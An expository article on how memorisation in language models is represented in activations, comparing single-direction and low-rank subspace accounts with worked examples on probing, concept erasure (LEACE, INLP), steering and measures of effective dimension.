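# Low-Rank Subspaces and Single Directions as Representations of Memorisation in Neural Networks

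## What memorisation, directions and subspaces are

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Most of their output is new, but they sometimes reproduce training text word for word, such as a software licence, the opening of a novel or, occasionally, someone's phone number. Researchers call this memorisation. It matters for privacy and copyright, and for judging whether a model worked out a correct answer or recalled it.

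Researchers also look for memorisation inside the network, in the numbers it computes as it runs. Some describe what they find as a single direction in a high-dimensional space, and others as a subspace spanned by several correlated directions. Whether these descriptions conflict depends on what each group means by "memorisation", which has at least four meanings in this literature.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

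Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. At each layer, the network holds a vector for every token, a list of usually thousands of numbers called the token's activation at that layer. Each layer computes an update from the token's own vector and from earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and most of the work on memorisation discussed here involves reading from it or writing to it.

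A direction is a vector of length one in this space. An activation's value on a direction is their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and it measures how much of the direction the activation contains. For example, if the activation is h = (2, 1, 4) and the direction is a = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the value of h on a is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 2. The orthogonal projection of h onto a is the point nearest to h on the line through a, which is 2a = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting this projection from h leaves (0.8, −0.6, 4), whose value on a is zero. In general, removing the direction a from h gives h − (a·h)a.

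All the combinations of a and a second direction, b = (1, 0, 0), make up a two-dimensional subspace, the plane of vectors whose last entry is zero. Because a and b are not at right angles (their inner product is 0.6), removing one and then the other does not clear both. After a is removed, the activation still has a value of 0.8 on b. Then removing b gives (0, −0.6, 4), which has a value of −0.48 on a instead of zero. Clearing both requires projecting the original activation onto the whole plane, which gives (2, 1, 0), and subtracting that projection, which leaves (0, 0, 4).

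The rank of an operation is the number of independent directions it uses. Removing the direction a has rank one, and removing the plane has rank two. Adding c = (0, 1, 0) to the list would not raise the rank to three, because c already lies in the plane. So three directions found for a property may span fewer than three dimensions.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. Researchers fit a direction and a threshold to labelled examples, then check whether these classify new examples correctly. A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means changing the activations during a run to change the output. For instance, adding 3a to the activation above raises its value on a from 2 to 5. Steering can also remove a component, as in the projection.

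The third tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), finds directions without requiring researchers to choose a property in advance. It is a separate network that learns to reconstruct activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers then look at which inputs activate an entry and try to work out what it represents.

### Verbatim memorisation

The usual definition of memorisation is behavioural and makes no mention of activations. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain it after some k-token prefix, and the model produces it from that prefix under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding means taking the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024),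 in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, put the same idea in the form that later work on steering uses:

A model has (n,k)-memorised a sequence of n tokens from its training data if greedy decoding from the first k tokens reproduces the remaining n − k tokens exactly.

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use the example sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". If each word and the number count as one token (real models split text more finely), the sentence has five tokens. It is (5,4)-memorised if it is in the training data and the model, given the first four tokens, continues with 555-0142. Real tests use longer sequences. On Pythia, a family of open models, Zhang and colleagues set k to 32 and n to 72, so the model must produce 40 correct tokens in a row.

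The length matters because a capable model can complete a good deal of text it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the greedy test on Wikipedia passages with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. The model reproduced a 10-token ending for 7.54% of training passages, but it also did so roughly 24% as often for comparable passages outside the training data. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore due to the text being predictable. Cooper and colleagues argue that any claim of memorisation needs this kind of matched comparison.

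Sakarvadia and colleagues avoid the problem by adding errors to the training data. They train small models on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, and in a few of these sequences they change an entry by one, for example replacing 12 with 11. A model that outputs 11 there must have stored that particular sequence, because the rule gives 12.

The greedy test can also miss memorised text. Suppose the model gives Alice's real number a probability of 30% and some wrong number 35%. Greedy decoding outputs the wrong number, so the sentence fails the test even though the model holds the right digits. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore also uses a probabilistic criterion, which counts a success if the probability that the model produces exactly the right ending when sampling reaches a threshold such as one in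 a thousand.

How much memorised text a model outputs also depends on the prompt. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "3.14159" and got the first 25 digits of pi. When they changed the prompt to "pi is 3.14159", they got 799. A researcher who tried only the shorter prompt would have underestimated how much of pi the model had memorised.

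### Four things that activations might represent

Suppose Alice's sentence was in the training data. A researcher looking for "memorisation" in the activations could look for at least four things.

One is the content of the text, here the digits 0142. The activations at the word "is" have to lead to those digits, and to different ones for Bob's number, so a representation of content is specific to a text, or at least to a fact.

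A recitation state would be a pattern in the activations that is present whenever the model reproduces stored text. It would be the same for Alice's number, the digits of pi and a software licence, so it would not show which one the model is reciting. If the user asks the model to write a poem instead, the recitation state would be absent, although Alice's sentence is still stored in the weights.

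Such a recitation state may not exist, or may not last through a whole passage. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training Pythia models on data with new sequences inserted, until the models could recite those sequences. They then replaced activations in the prompt, one position and layer at a time, with activations from unrelated text. If the next token of the recitation depended on the original activation, it should change. Only some tokens depended on the prompt in this way, and ordinary language modelling produced the rest. One might expect this from Alice's sentence, where any competent model predicts "is" after "Alice's phone number" and needs memory only for the digits. Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorisation is intertwined with the model's general abilities and has no mechanism of its own. If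 they are right, a clean recitation state is less likely to exist.

A training trace is information about whether a text was in the training data. The model doesn't need to recite anything for a researcher to look for one. The researcher can give the model Alice's whole sentence and an invented sentence about Carol, then check whether the activations differ in a way that reveals which one was in the training data.

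A model can retain a trace of a passage without reciting it. Cooper and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to 50-token passages from books, and compared these probabilities with those for passages from a matched book outside its training data. For some books, a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ was higher than that of any passage in the comparison book. No feasible amount of sampling would produce such a passage, yet the model has evidently retained something of it. This evidence comes from output probabilities, not activations.

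A model can also reproduce text it has not memorised. If a user types Carol's invented number and asks the model to repeat it, the model can do so even if training left no trace of the number. Cooper and colleagues tried this with 3,000 training sequences and 3,000 others, and the model repeated both kinds at the same rate. Huang and colleagues found less contrived examples among sequences that Pythia 6.9B appeared to have memorised after very few occurrences. Over half of these sequences were templated texts whose variable parts the prompt usually supplied, and others were simple patterns such as runs of ordered numbers. Some were more common in the data than string matching had suggested. Others did not need to be memorised, because an earlier checkpoint that had not yet been trained on them could already complete them.

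Recall mode, the broadest of the four, is a state in which the model answers from stored knowledge instead of reasoning. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contrasts recall questions like "What is the capital city of the USA?" with reasoning questions like "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?". The model can name the capital without reproducing any particular training text. Similarly, if somebody asks how to contact Alice and the model replies "you could try 555-0142", it has recalled a fact but not reproduced the training sentence. The model could also be in recall mode and get the number wrong.

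Recitation, training trace, recall mode and content probably do not all have the same geometry. The first three are each roughly a yes-or-no property or a matter of degree, so a single direction could in principle carry any of them. Content probably needs more than a handful of directions, because a model that has memorised thousands of texts has to keep them apart. A finding that "memorisation is low-rank" is therefore quite plausible for a state that many texts share, but much less plausible for the texts themselves.

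### The dispute

Zhang and colleagues propose Gated Subspace Steering, a method for suppressing recitation by steering. They wrote in the introduction to the first version of their paper (February 2026) that memorisation "typically manifests along multiple correlated directions rather than a single vector". By memorisation they mean verbatim reproduction under the (n,k) definition, so their claim is about the activations of a model that is reciting, or about to recite, a training text. The claim comes closest to describing the recitation state, but their method learns from particular memorised texts and could also pick up the content of those texts.

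The strong form of this claim belongs to the first version. A later version drops that sentence from its introduction. Its main tables are based on rank-one interventions, and Zhang and colleagues add that the stability of the subspaces they measure "does not show that all memorization is low-dimensional".

Hong and colleagues postulate that a single direction in the residual stream mediates the model's capacity for reasoning. They compute one direction per layer by subtracting the mean activation on memory questions from the mean on reasoning questions. They support the causal claim with steering as well as measurements. A high value along the direction goes with reasoning, and a low or negative value goes with what they call "memorization mode". They note that work on privacy and copyright uses "memorization" to mean verbatim reproduction, but they use it to mean poor generalisation in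 reasoning, as when a model solves a familiar problem but fails once somebody changes the numbers.

The two groups count the dimensions of different things. A single direction is a one-dimensional subspace, so one group proposes one dimension and the other proposes several, but these claims don't necessarily conflict. Both would be right if one direction separated recall from reasoning while the recitation of training text spread over several. Evidence against one group's claim would not support the other's.

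The two senses of memorisation are closest on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that both groups use. Hong and colleagues suspect that their models saw some of these problems in training and answer them partly from memory. Zhang and colleagues train models further on GSM8K and count how often the models reproduce the opening of a training answer exactly. A model that remembered a solution and reworded it would be relying on memory in Hong and colleagues' sense, but the exact-match test would not detect it.

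## When one direction is enough to read, erase or change a property

Researchers who agree on what memorisation means can still disagree about how many directions it takes up, because one may count the directions needed to read the property from the activations, another those needed to erase it, and another those needed to change the model's behaviour. These three counts can differ even for the same property in the same network.

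In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested reading, erasing and changing one property, whether an answer is correct, in 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. To read it, they trained probes inside small subspaces chosen for their covariance with the label. In every model, the probes did best with two to eight dimensions and worse with more. In GPT-2, the probe's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one) fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. To erase the property, they removed the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, and detection dropped to chance. To change it, they used distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace where swapping the activations of a correct and an incorrect answer flips the prediction. The subspaces it found had at most five dimensions.

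Only the swapping experiment puts an upper bound on how many dimensions the network itself uses. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property always reads along one direction, and fitting it in an eight-dimensional subspace only widens the range of possible directions. Linear erasure of a yes-or-no property also never needs to remove more than one direction, however many dimensions the network uses.

### Why one direction always erases a yes-or-no label

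Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) that linear probes can learn nothing about a label if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. A linear probe's average output on a class equals its output at the class mean. Because the loss functions used to train probes are convex, variation around that average cannot lower the expected loss. The probe therefore does no better than it would if it received the class mean in place of each activation. If the means are all equal, that would be the same vector every time, and the probe could do no better than a constant guess.

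Making the class means equal is enough to erase a label linearly. With two classes, memorised and not memorised, the means differ along a single direction, so projecting out that direction makes them equal, however many dimensions the activations have.

The general case uses the cross-covariance matrix, which records how each entry of the activation varies with each class label. If class j has probability pⱼ and mean μⱼ, and the overall mean is μ, the matrix's column for class j is

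pⱼ(μⱼ − μ).

An eraser works if it sends every column to zero. The columns add up to zero, because the overall mean is the weighted average of the class means, so at most k − 1 of the k columns are independent. Two classes therefore need at most one direction. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, labelled with 18 tags, from the language model BERT, this removed exactly 17 dimensions, the maximum for 18 classes. Their method also works for numerical labels if success is measured by squared error, so erasing a score for how much of a text the model reproduces would also need only one direction.

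This argument holds for any labelled collection of vectors, whether or not they come from a neural network. Researchers could therefore erase "memorised or not" with one direction even if the network used eight, so their success doesn't show that the network uses only one. It would be more informative if a direction fitted on some texts also erased the label on very different texts, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

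Erasure can succeed without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) when it recites a software licence, (0, 1) when it recites a phone number, and (0, 0) on ordinary text. If licences and phone numbers are equally common, the mean for recited text is (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means lies along the diagonal. Projecting it out turns the licence activation into (0.5, −0.5) and the phone-number activation into (−0.5, 0.5). The mean for recited text is now (0, 0), the same as for ordinary text, so the erasure is complete by the standard above.

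Suppose the next layer has a neuron that switches on when the first entry exceeds 0.4 and another that does the same for the second entry, and that either neuron alone can start recitation. Both still work after the erasure. Labelling licences and phone numbers as separate classes would have required removing two directions, which would have stopped both neurons. The erasure removed only one direction because all recited text had been put in one class.

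Equal means prevent a probe from lowering its expected loss, but some threshold may still classify well above chance. Suppose nine memorised texts have a value of 1 on some direction, a tenth has −9, and ten ordinary texts all have 0. Both means are zero, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 texts correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUC, which depends on how a probe ranks examples and can stay above chance when the means are equal.

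### The best direction to read is often the wrong one to erase

Suppose activations have two entries, with mean (0, 0) for ordinary texts and (2, 1) for memorised texts, so the difference of means is δ = (2, 1). Within each group the entries are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1, so the covariance matrix is Σ = diag(4, 1). Memorisation shifts the first entry more, but that entry is also noisier.

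To compare directions, take the gap between the two group means along a direction w and divide it by the standard deviation within a group:

separation = (w·δ) / √(wᵀΣw).

The direction with the greatest separation is Σ⁻¹δ, which here is (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1), though its length doesn't affect the separation. The gap along it is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the variance is 0.25 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 2, so the separation is 2/√2, or 1.41 standard deviations. If the groups are normally distributed and equally large, a probe that reads along this direction is right 76% of the time. Reading along the difference of means gives a separation of 5/√17 = 1.21, and 73% accuracy.

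For erasure, the difference of means works better than the best probe. Projecting out the best probe leaves the perpendicular direction, (2, −1). The gap along it is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 and the variance is 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17, so a second probe has a separation of 3/√17 = 0.73 and is right 64% of the time. Projecting out the difference of means leaves (1, −2), along which the gap is 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, so a second probe does no better than chance.

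The best probe gives less weight to the first entry because it is noisy, but memorisation shifts this entry most. Removing the probe's direction therefore leaves much of the shift behind. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the vector that a feature adds to the activation its representation vector, and the vector that reads the feature its probe vector. A probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of other features, or those features will disturb the reading. Garg and colleagues show that it can also be almost perpendicular to its own feature's representation vector. In the example above, (2, 1) is the representation vector and (0.5, 1) is the probe vector, and the angle between them is about 37 degrees.

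The same distinction may explain part of the result on correctness. Cho and colleagues found that the difference of means reads correctness with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.91, and that their larger subspaces added 0.057 on average. In the worked example, memorisation shifts the activations along only one line, yet a probe that can use the whole plane does better than one confined to the difference of means (1.41 against 1.21). So performance may peak at several dimensions partly because a probe needs the extra dimensions to correct for background noise.

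LEACE uses both vectors. For a yes-or-no label, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ,

where w is the best probe. It measures the label along w and subtracts along δ. This is the smallest change, on average, that makes the class means equal. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simply projecting out one direction is the special case of LEACE for a single label when the activations vary equally in all directions. Real activations don't, which is why some methods whiten them first.

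### Why repeated erasure overstates the dimension

Before LEACE, a popular way to erase a property was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It trains a linear classifier, projects the classifier's direction out of every activation, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. The number of rounds isn't necessarily the dimension of the property, even though each direction INLP finds is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

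Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to gender in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. A linear classifier at first separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3%. They concluded that gender is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the gender experiments with differences of means and found that one projection was enough to erase gender linearly, where INLP needed 10 to 15. They explain that INLP used support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary according to the examples nearest to it and ignore those further inside each class. Removing the direction such a classifier finds can leave most of the two classes well apart. They also found that adding random projections after their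 own reproduced INLP's other effects on the word vectors, which suggests that much of what INLP removes has little to do with gender.

The problem would remain with a different classifier. In the worked example above, INLP with the best possible probe would remove (0.5, 1), still find a signal, and then remove (2, −1). This would give a count of two dimensions and leave no activation at all.

The same thing can happen even with a perfect probe. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, one entry x₁ and the label z are each +1 or −1 at random, and the other entry is x₂ = x₁ + z. A probe that computes x₂ − x₁ recovers the label without error. Removing the probe's direction leaves x₁ + x₂ = 2x₁ + z, which can be 3, 1, −1 or −3. Guessing z = +1 for 3 and z = −1 for everything else is right in three cases out of four, so INLP would go on to a second round. Removing x₂, the only entry the label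 affects, would have erased the label in one step.

INLP can greatly overcount the dimensions that represent a property. On the part-of-speech task where LEACE removed 17 dimensions, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better afterwards than guessing the most common tag. INLP can find many perpendicular directions that each predict a property to some extent, even when the property shifts the activations along only one.

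In the difference-of-means method, a few outliers can pull a class's mean far from most of the class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing the mean with a kind of multidimensional median, which has better guarantees but requires too much computation to find exactly in high dimensions.

### What erasing and steering do to behaviour

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the activations and checking whether the model behaves differently. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random subspaces of the same rank left the loss at 0.69, so the model evidently relies on part of speech. But SAL, an older method that uses orthogonal projections of the same rank, raised the loss to 3.24. Two methods that erase the same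 property with the same number of directions can therefore affect the model very differently, depending on what else they disturb.

The layer where a property is easiest to read may not be the one where erasing it does the most damage. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, the damage was greatest at layer 11, although previous research had found that probes read part of speech best at earlier layers.

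A later layer can also undo an erasure. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes using rank-one LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent from the residual stream. After one attention sub-layer, linear probes could read the measure almost as well as without the erasure. The experiment doesn't settle whether the network recomputed the old representation or formed a different one. Either way, enough information survived the erasure for a linear signal to reappear.

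Steering has the opposite problem, because one direction may be enough to start a behaviour but not to stop it. In the example with licences and phone numbers, adding 1 to the first entry starts recitation on ordinary text, but clearing that entry would not stop the model from reciting phone numbers. Successful steering therefore shows only that a direction is sufficient for a particular change, and other directions may also produce it.

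Tests can also miss failures if they use only prompts about the concept being replaced. *MidSteer* compares methods for making the language model Qwen2.5-14B-instruct write about motorcycles when the prompt asks about horses. Ordinary steering and a LEACE-based version both did this, but they failed when the prompt was already about motorcycles, because they didn't distinguish between switching from horse to motorcycle and switching back.

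### A property that needs two dimensions

Some properties produce no difference between class means. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent and normally distributed around zero, and let the label be the sign of their product. Both classes are symmetrical about the origin, so both means are zero. LEACE would remove nothing, because the label already counts as erased under its definition. A linear probe trained in the usual way would also learn nothing.

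A non-linear reader can recover the label perfectly, but only from both entries. On its own, x₁ is useless because x₂ is equally likely to have either sign. The sum x₁ + x₂ is more helpful, because the signs probably match when it is far from zero. A good cut-off on its absolute value gives the right label 75% of the time. No single direction can recover the label perfectly, because all the activations with a given value on a direction lie along a line, and nearly every line across the plane passes through both classes.

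Removing one direction, x₁, erases the label from every reader, linear or not, because x₂ by itself contains no information about the label. Changing the label also takes one direction, because reversing the sign of x₁ is enough. Ordinary steering, which adds a fixed vector, would fail. Adding 3 to x₁ moves (−1, −1) out of the positive class, but it also moves (−1, 1) into it. So this property takes two directions to read, none to erase from linear readers, one to erase completely and one to change.

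Real networks can retain information in similar ways. After 35 rounds of INLP had reduced linear classifiers of gender to chance, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The k − 1 rule has no counterpart for non-linear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that tries to match the whole distributions of the classes. The user chooses the rank, because more thorough erasure removes more of the other information. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can block every non-linear classifier without doing damage, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the label in encrypted form.

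In an ideal case, a method that completely erases a property can also be used to change it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) treats complete erasure as making the erased activation statistically independent of the property. If a decoder can rebuild the original activation exactly from the erased one and the property's value, then, under a mild further condition, giving the decoder a different value changes only that property. Linear erasure alone does not guarantee this.

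### Irreducible features

The product example needs two directions to read, but it would be odd to call the pair one two-dimensional feature. It is two separate quantities that somebody has combined into a label. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that draws this distinction. For them, a feature is a function that assigns a vector f to each input on which it is active. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of f splits it into parts a and b that meet at least one of these conditions:

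- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The distribution is a mixture of two that don't overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. This covers features that are never active together.

If no rotation and shift does this, the feature is irreducible. Latitude and longitude could be reducible under the first condition, and a separate direction for each dog breed could be reducible under the second. The two entries in the product example are also reducible because they are independent, as is the pair of directions for licences and phone numbers, because the model never outputs both at once.

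The days of the week are a better candidate for a property that needs two directions. Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and found that the days lie in order around a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A day's horizontal position on the circle limits its vertical position to one or two values, so the coordinates are dependent under any rotation. Real data rarely fit the definition of such a property exactly, so they measure the lowest mutual information between coordinates over all rotations, and the largest share of inputs that fall close to zero on some direction. Of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 directions, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two measures.

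Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is purely statistical, so they also tested whether models use the circles. They asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday, moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 also has a circle of days, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so having the circle didn't mean the model could use it for this task.

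*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tests whether activations represent two parameters of a distribution, μ and σ, in separate subspaces. If they did, adding the effects of changing each parameter alone would predict the effect of changing both. The predicted activation positions did not match the real ones. This suggests that the model represents the parameters jointly, though testing whether effects add is different from testing for statistical dependence.

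Memorisation could be an irreducible feature only if it were more than a yes-or-no label, because two values always lie on one line. A recitation state might represent both how closely the model is following a stored text and how far through the text it has got. If these quantities varied independently, they would be two features. Correlation alone wouldn't make them one, because correlated normal variables become independent after a suitable rotation. The dependence would have to remain after every rotation, as it does for the days of the week.

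Researchers would then need to show that the model uses the feature. They could move the activation to the point in the subspace that corresponds to a later part of the text, hold the rest of the activation at its average, and see whether the model continues from there. This could easily fail, because if verbatim memorisation has no mechanism of its own, as Huang and colleagues argue, the model may have no state that tracks the whole passage.

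## Correlated directions and how many dimensions they span

The claim that memorisation lies along several correlated directions could mean that the directions point almost the same way, so the cosine of the angle between them is high. It could also mean that the activations' projections onto them rise and fall together from text to text. Unlike the cosine, this second kind of correlation also depends on which texts the researchers use.

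### Similar directions and similar values

Activations can have perfectly correlated values along perpendicular directions. Suppose the activations for three texts are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of zero, yet each text has the same value on both. Such dependence is normal in language models. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) splits each activation into a part inside a concept's subspace and a part perpendicular to it, and notes that the two parts are statistically dependent because the same context produces both.

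Directions that point roughly the same way can also have uncorrelated values. Let a = (2, 1)/√5 and b = (2, −1)/√5, whose cosine is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, and suppose that these four activations are equally common:

| Activation | Value on a | Value on b |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.79 | 0 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 1.79 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | −1.79 |
| (−1, −2) | −1.79 | 0 |

Both values average zero and so does their product, so the correlation is zero. The directions agree on the first entry and disagree on the second, but the second entry varies more, which cancels the agreement. In general, the covariance between the values is aᵀΣb, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, while the cosine is aᵀb. The two senses of "correlated" coincide if the activations vary equally in all directions.

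The distinction matters for erasure. In the three-text example, removing (1, 0) leaves the values on (0, 1) unchanged, so a probe can still recover everything it could before. If two directions have a high cosine, removing one also removes much of the other. But a high cosine doesn't show that two directions represent the same thing. Garg and colleagues prove that different features can have almost parallel representation vectors, unless the representation and probe vectors all have lengths close to one.

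### Ten directions with a cosine of 0.6

Suppose researchers compute one direction from each of ten memorised texts, and every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.6. A cosine of 0.6 is not unusually high for related directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors for different prompt cues and reports mean cosines of 0.71 in one model and 0.88 in two others. Two random directions in a space with the same number of dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

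The Gram matrix contains the inner product of every pair of vectors, so here it has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues show how the vectors' total squared length divides among perpendicular directions. Multiplying the matrix by a column of ten ones gives 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4 in every row, so 6.4 is the eigenvalue for the direction of the ten vectors' average. Multiplying it by a column whose entries sum to zero, such as (1, −1, 0, …, 0), gives the same column times 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. There are nine linearly independent columns like this, so the other nine eigenvalues are all 0.4.

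The eigenvalues add up to 10, the total squared length of the ten unit vectors, so the shared direction carries 64% of the total and each of the other nine carries 4%. Each vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the shared direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) averages this kind of cosine to measure how well a steering vector represents the individual activation differences it is computed from.

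None of the eigenvalues is zero, so the ten vectors span ten dimensions, but they use those dimensions very unequally. The participation ratio takes this into account:

(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares) = 10² / (6.4² + 9 × 0.4²) = 100/42.4 ≈ 2.4.

If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is n. The ratio is lower when the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, so it cannot exceed the rank. Neuroscientists use the ratio for the same purpose. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) describes a case in which signals between two groups of neurons formally occupy ten dimensions but have an effective dimensionality close to two.

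Adding more texts would hardly change this measure of effective rank. For n vectors with pairwise cosine c, it equals n / (1 + (n − 1)c²), which stays below 1/c², or about 2.8 when c = 0.6. The ordinary rank would rise by one with each new text until it reached the dimension of the activation space.

Other reasonable ways of counting give different answers for the same ten vectors:

| Way of counting | Dimensions |
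|---|---|
| Directions needed for 60% of the squared length | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 2.4 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 4.2 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the squared length | 8 |
| Participation ratio after subtracting the average vector | 9 |
| Rank | 10 |

The entropy-based measure treats the eigenvalues' shares as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that this measure is more sensitive than the participation ratio to a long tail of small eigenvalues. Here the tail consists of nine directions. Subtracting the average vector removes the shared direction and leaves nine equal eigenvalues.

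One group could correctly describe these vectors as mostly one direction and another could correctly describe them as a subspace, differing only in how much they were willing to leave out. The percentages refer to squared length, which can differ from influence on the output. A later layer might be unaffected by the shared direction but strongly affected by one that carries only 4% of the squared length.

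### Removing directions that overlap

Overlap causes trouble when researchers try to remove several directions at once. Take two unit vectors a and b with a cosine of 0.6, and an activation h that equals a. Its value is 1 on a and 0.6 on b. Subtracting both projections gives

h − 1a − 0.6b = −0.6b.

The projection of the activation h onto b was 0.6 and is now −0.6, so the intervention reversed its sign instead of removing it. Projecting out the plane that a and b span leaves zero, because h lies in that plane.

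The error grows with the number of directions. If an activation lies along the shared direction of the ten vectors above, which represents what the texts have in common, subtracting its ten projections separately removes 6.4 times the activation and leaves −5.4 times the original. For an activation along one of the other nine directions, which represent what distinguishes the texts, the same procedure removes only 40%. The factors 6.4 and 0.4 are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix.

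Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, avoid this by projecting out the joint span. If the rows of V are the directions, the projection onto their span is

P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁺V,

and the intervention replaces h with h − Ph. VVᵀ is the Gram matrix, and the superscript plus stands for the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when the directions are independent and still works when some are redundant. In the example with a and b, V turns h into its values (1, 0.6). The inverse Gram matrix turns these into (1, 0), the amounts of a and b that actually make up h. The method therefore subtracts a once and b not at all.

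Removing overlapping directions one at a time may not clear them all, as in the earlier example of a plane, and the result depends on the order. Removing a first leaves nothing of h, while removing b and then a leaves a vector of length 0.48. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) describes a similar problem with weights instead of activations. When its sequential method combines the weight changes from several fine-tuned models, it filters later models' changes against more directions than earlier ones and doesn't filter the first model's changes at all. Joint projection gives the same result in any order.

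Adding overlapping directions can also have unwanted effects. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make a model less sycophantic but warmer. Steering against sycophancy alone reduced the warmth score from 61.5% to 26.5%, and also adding a warmth vector raised it only to 30%. They then described each activation by its coordinates along the two vectors within their joint span, so they could change one coordinate without changing the other. This raised warmth to 42% at the same level of sycophancy, still below the original 61.5%. They attribute the remaining loss partly to a real connection between the traits. A change of coordinates can correct for overlap between vectors, but it can't make two behaviours independent if the model's later layers link them.

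### How the measure of angle changes the answer

We can't tell whether a cosine of 0.6 is high without knowing the typical cosine between unrelated vectors. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the example of a word whose vectors in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. If random pairs of words average 0.99, this word's vectors are unusually varied, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that context hardly matters.

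Raw activations often have high cosines because they share a large mean. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), 2,000 randomly chosen BERT vectors had an average pairwise cosine of 0.821, which fell to 0.002 after whitening. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a language model's activations for 169 demographic groups had a median cosine of about 0.90 at one layer. Once the mean was removed, the remaining variation spread over several dimensions, with the top three accounting for 31%, 20% and 12%. Subtracting the mean made the activations match survey data better overall, but worse within each of the three types of group where the comparison was repeated.

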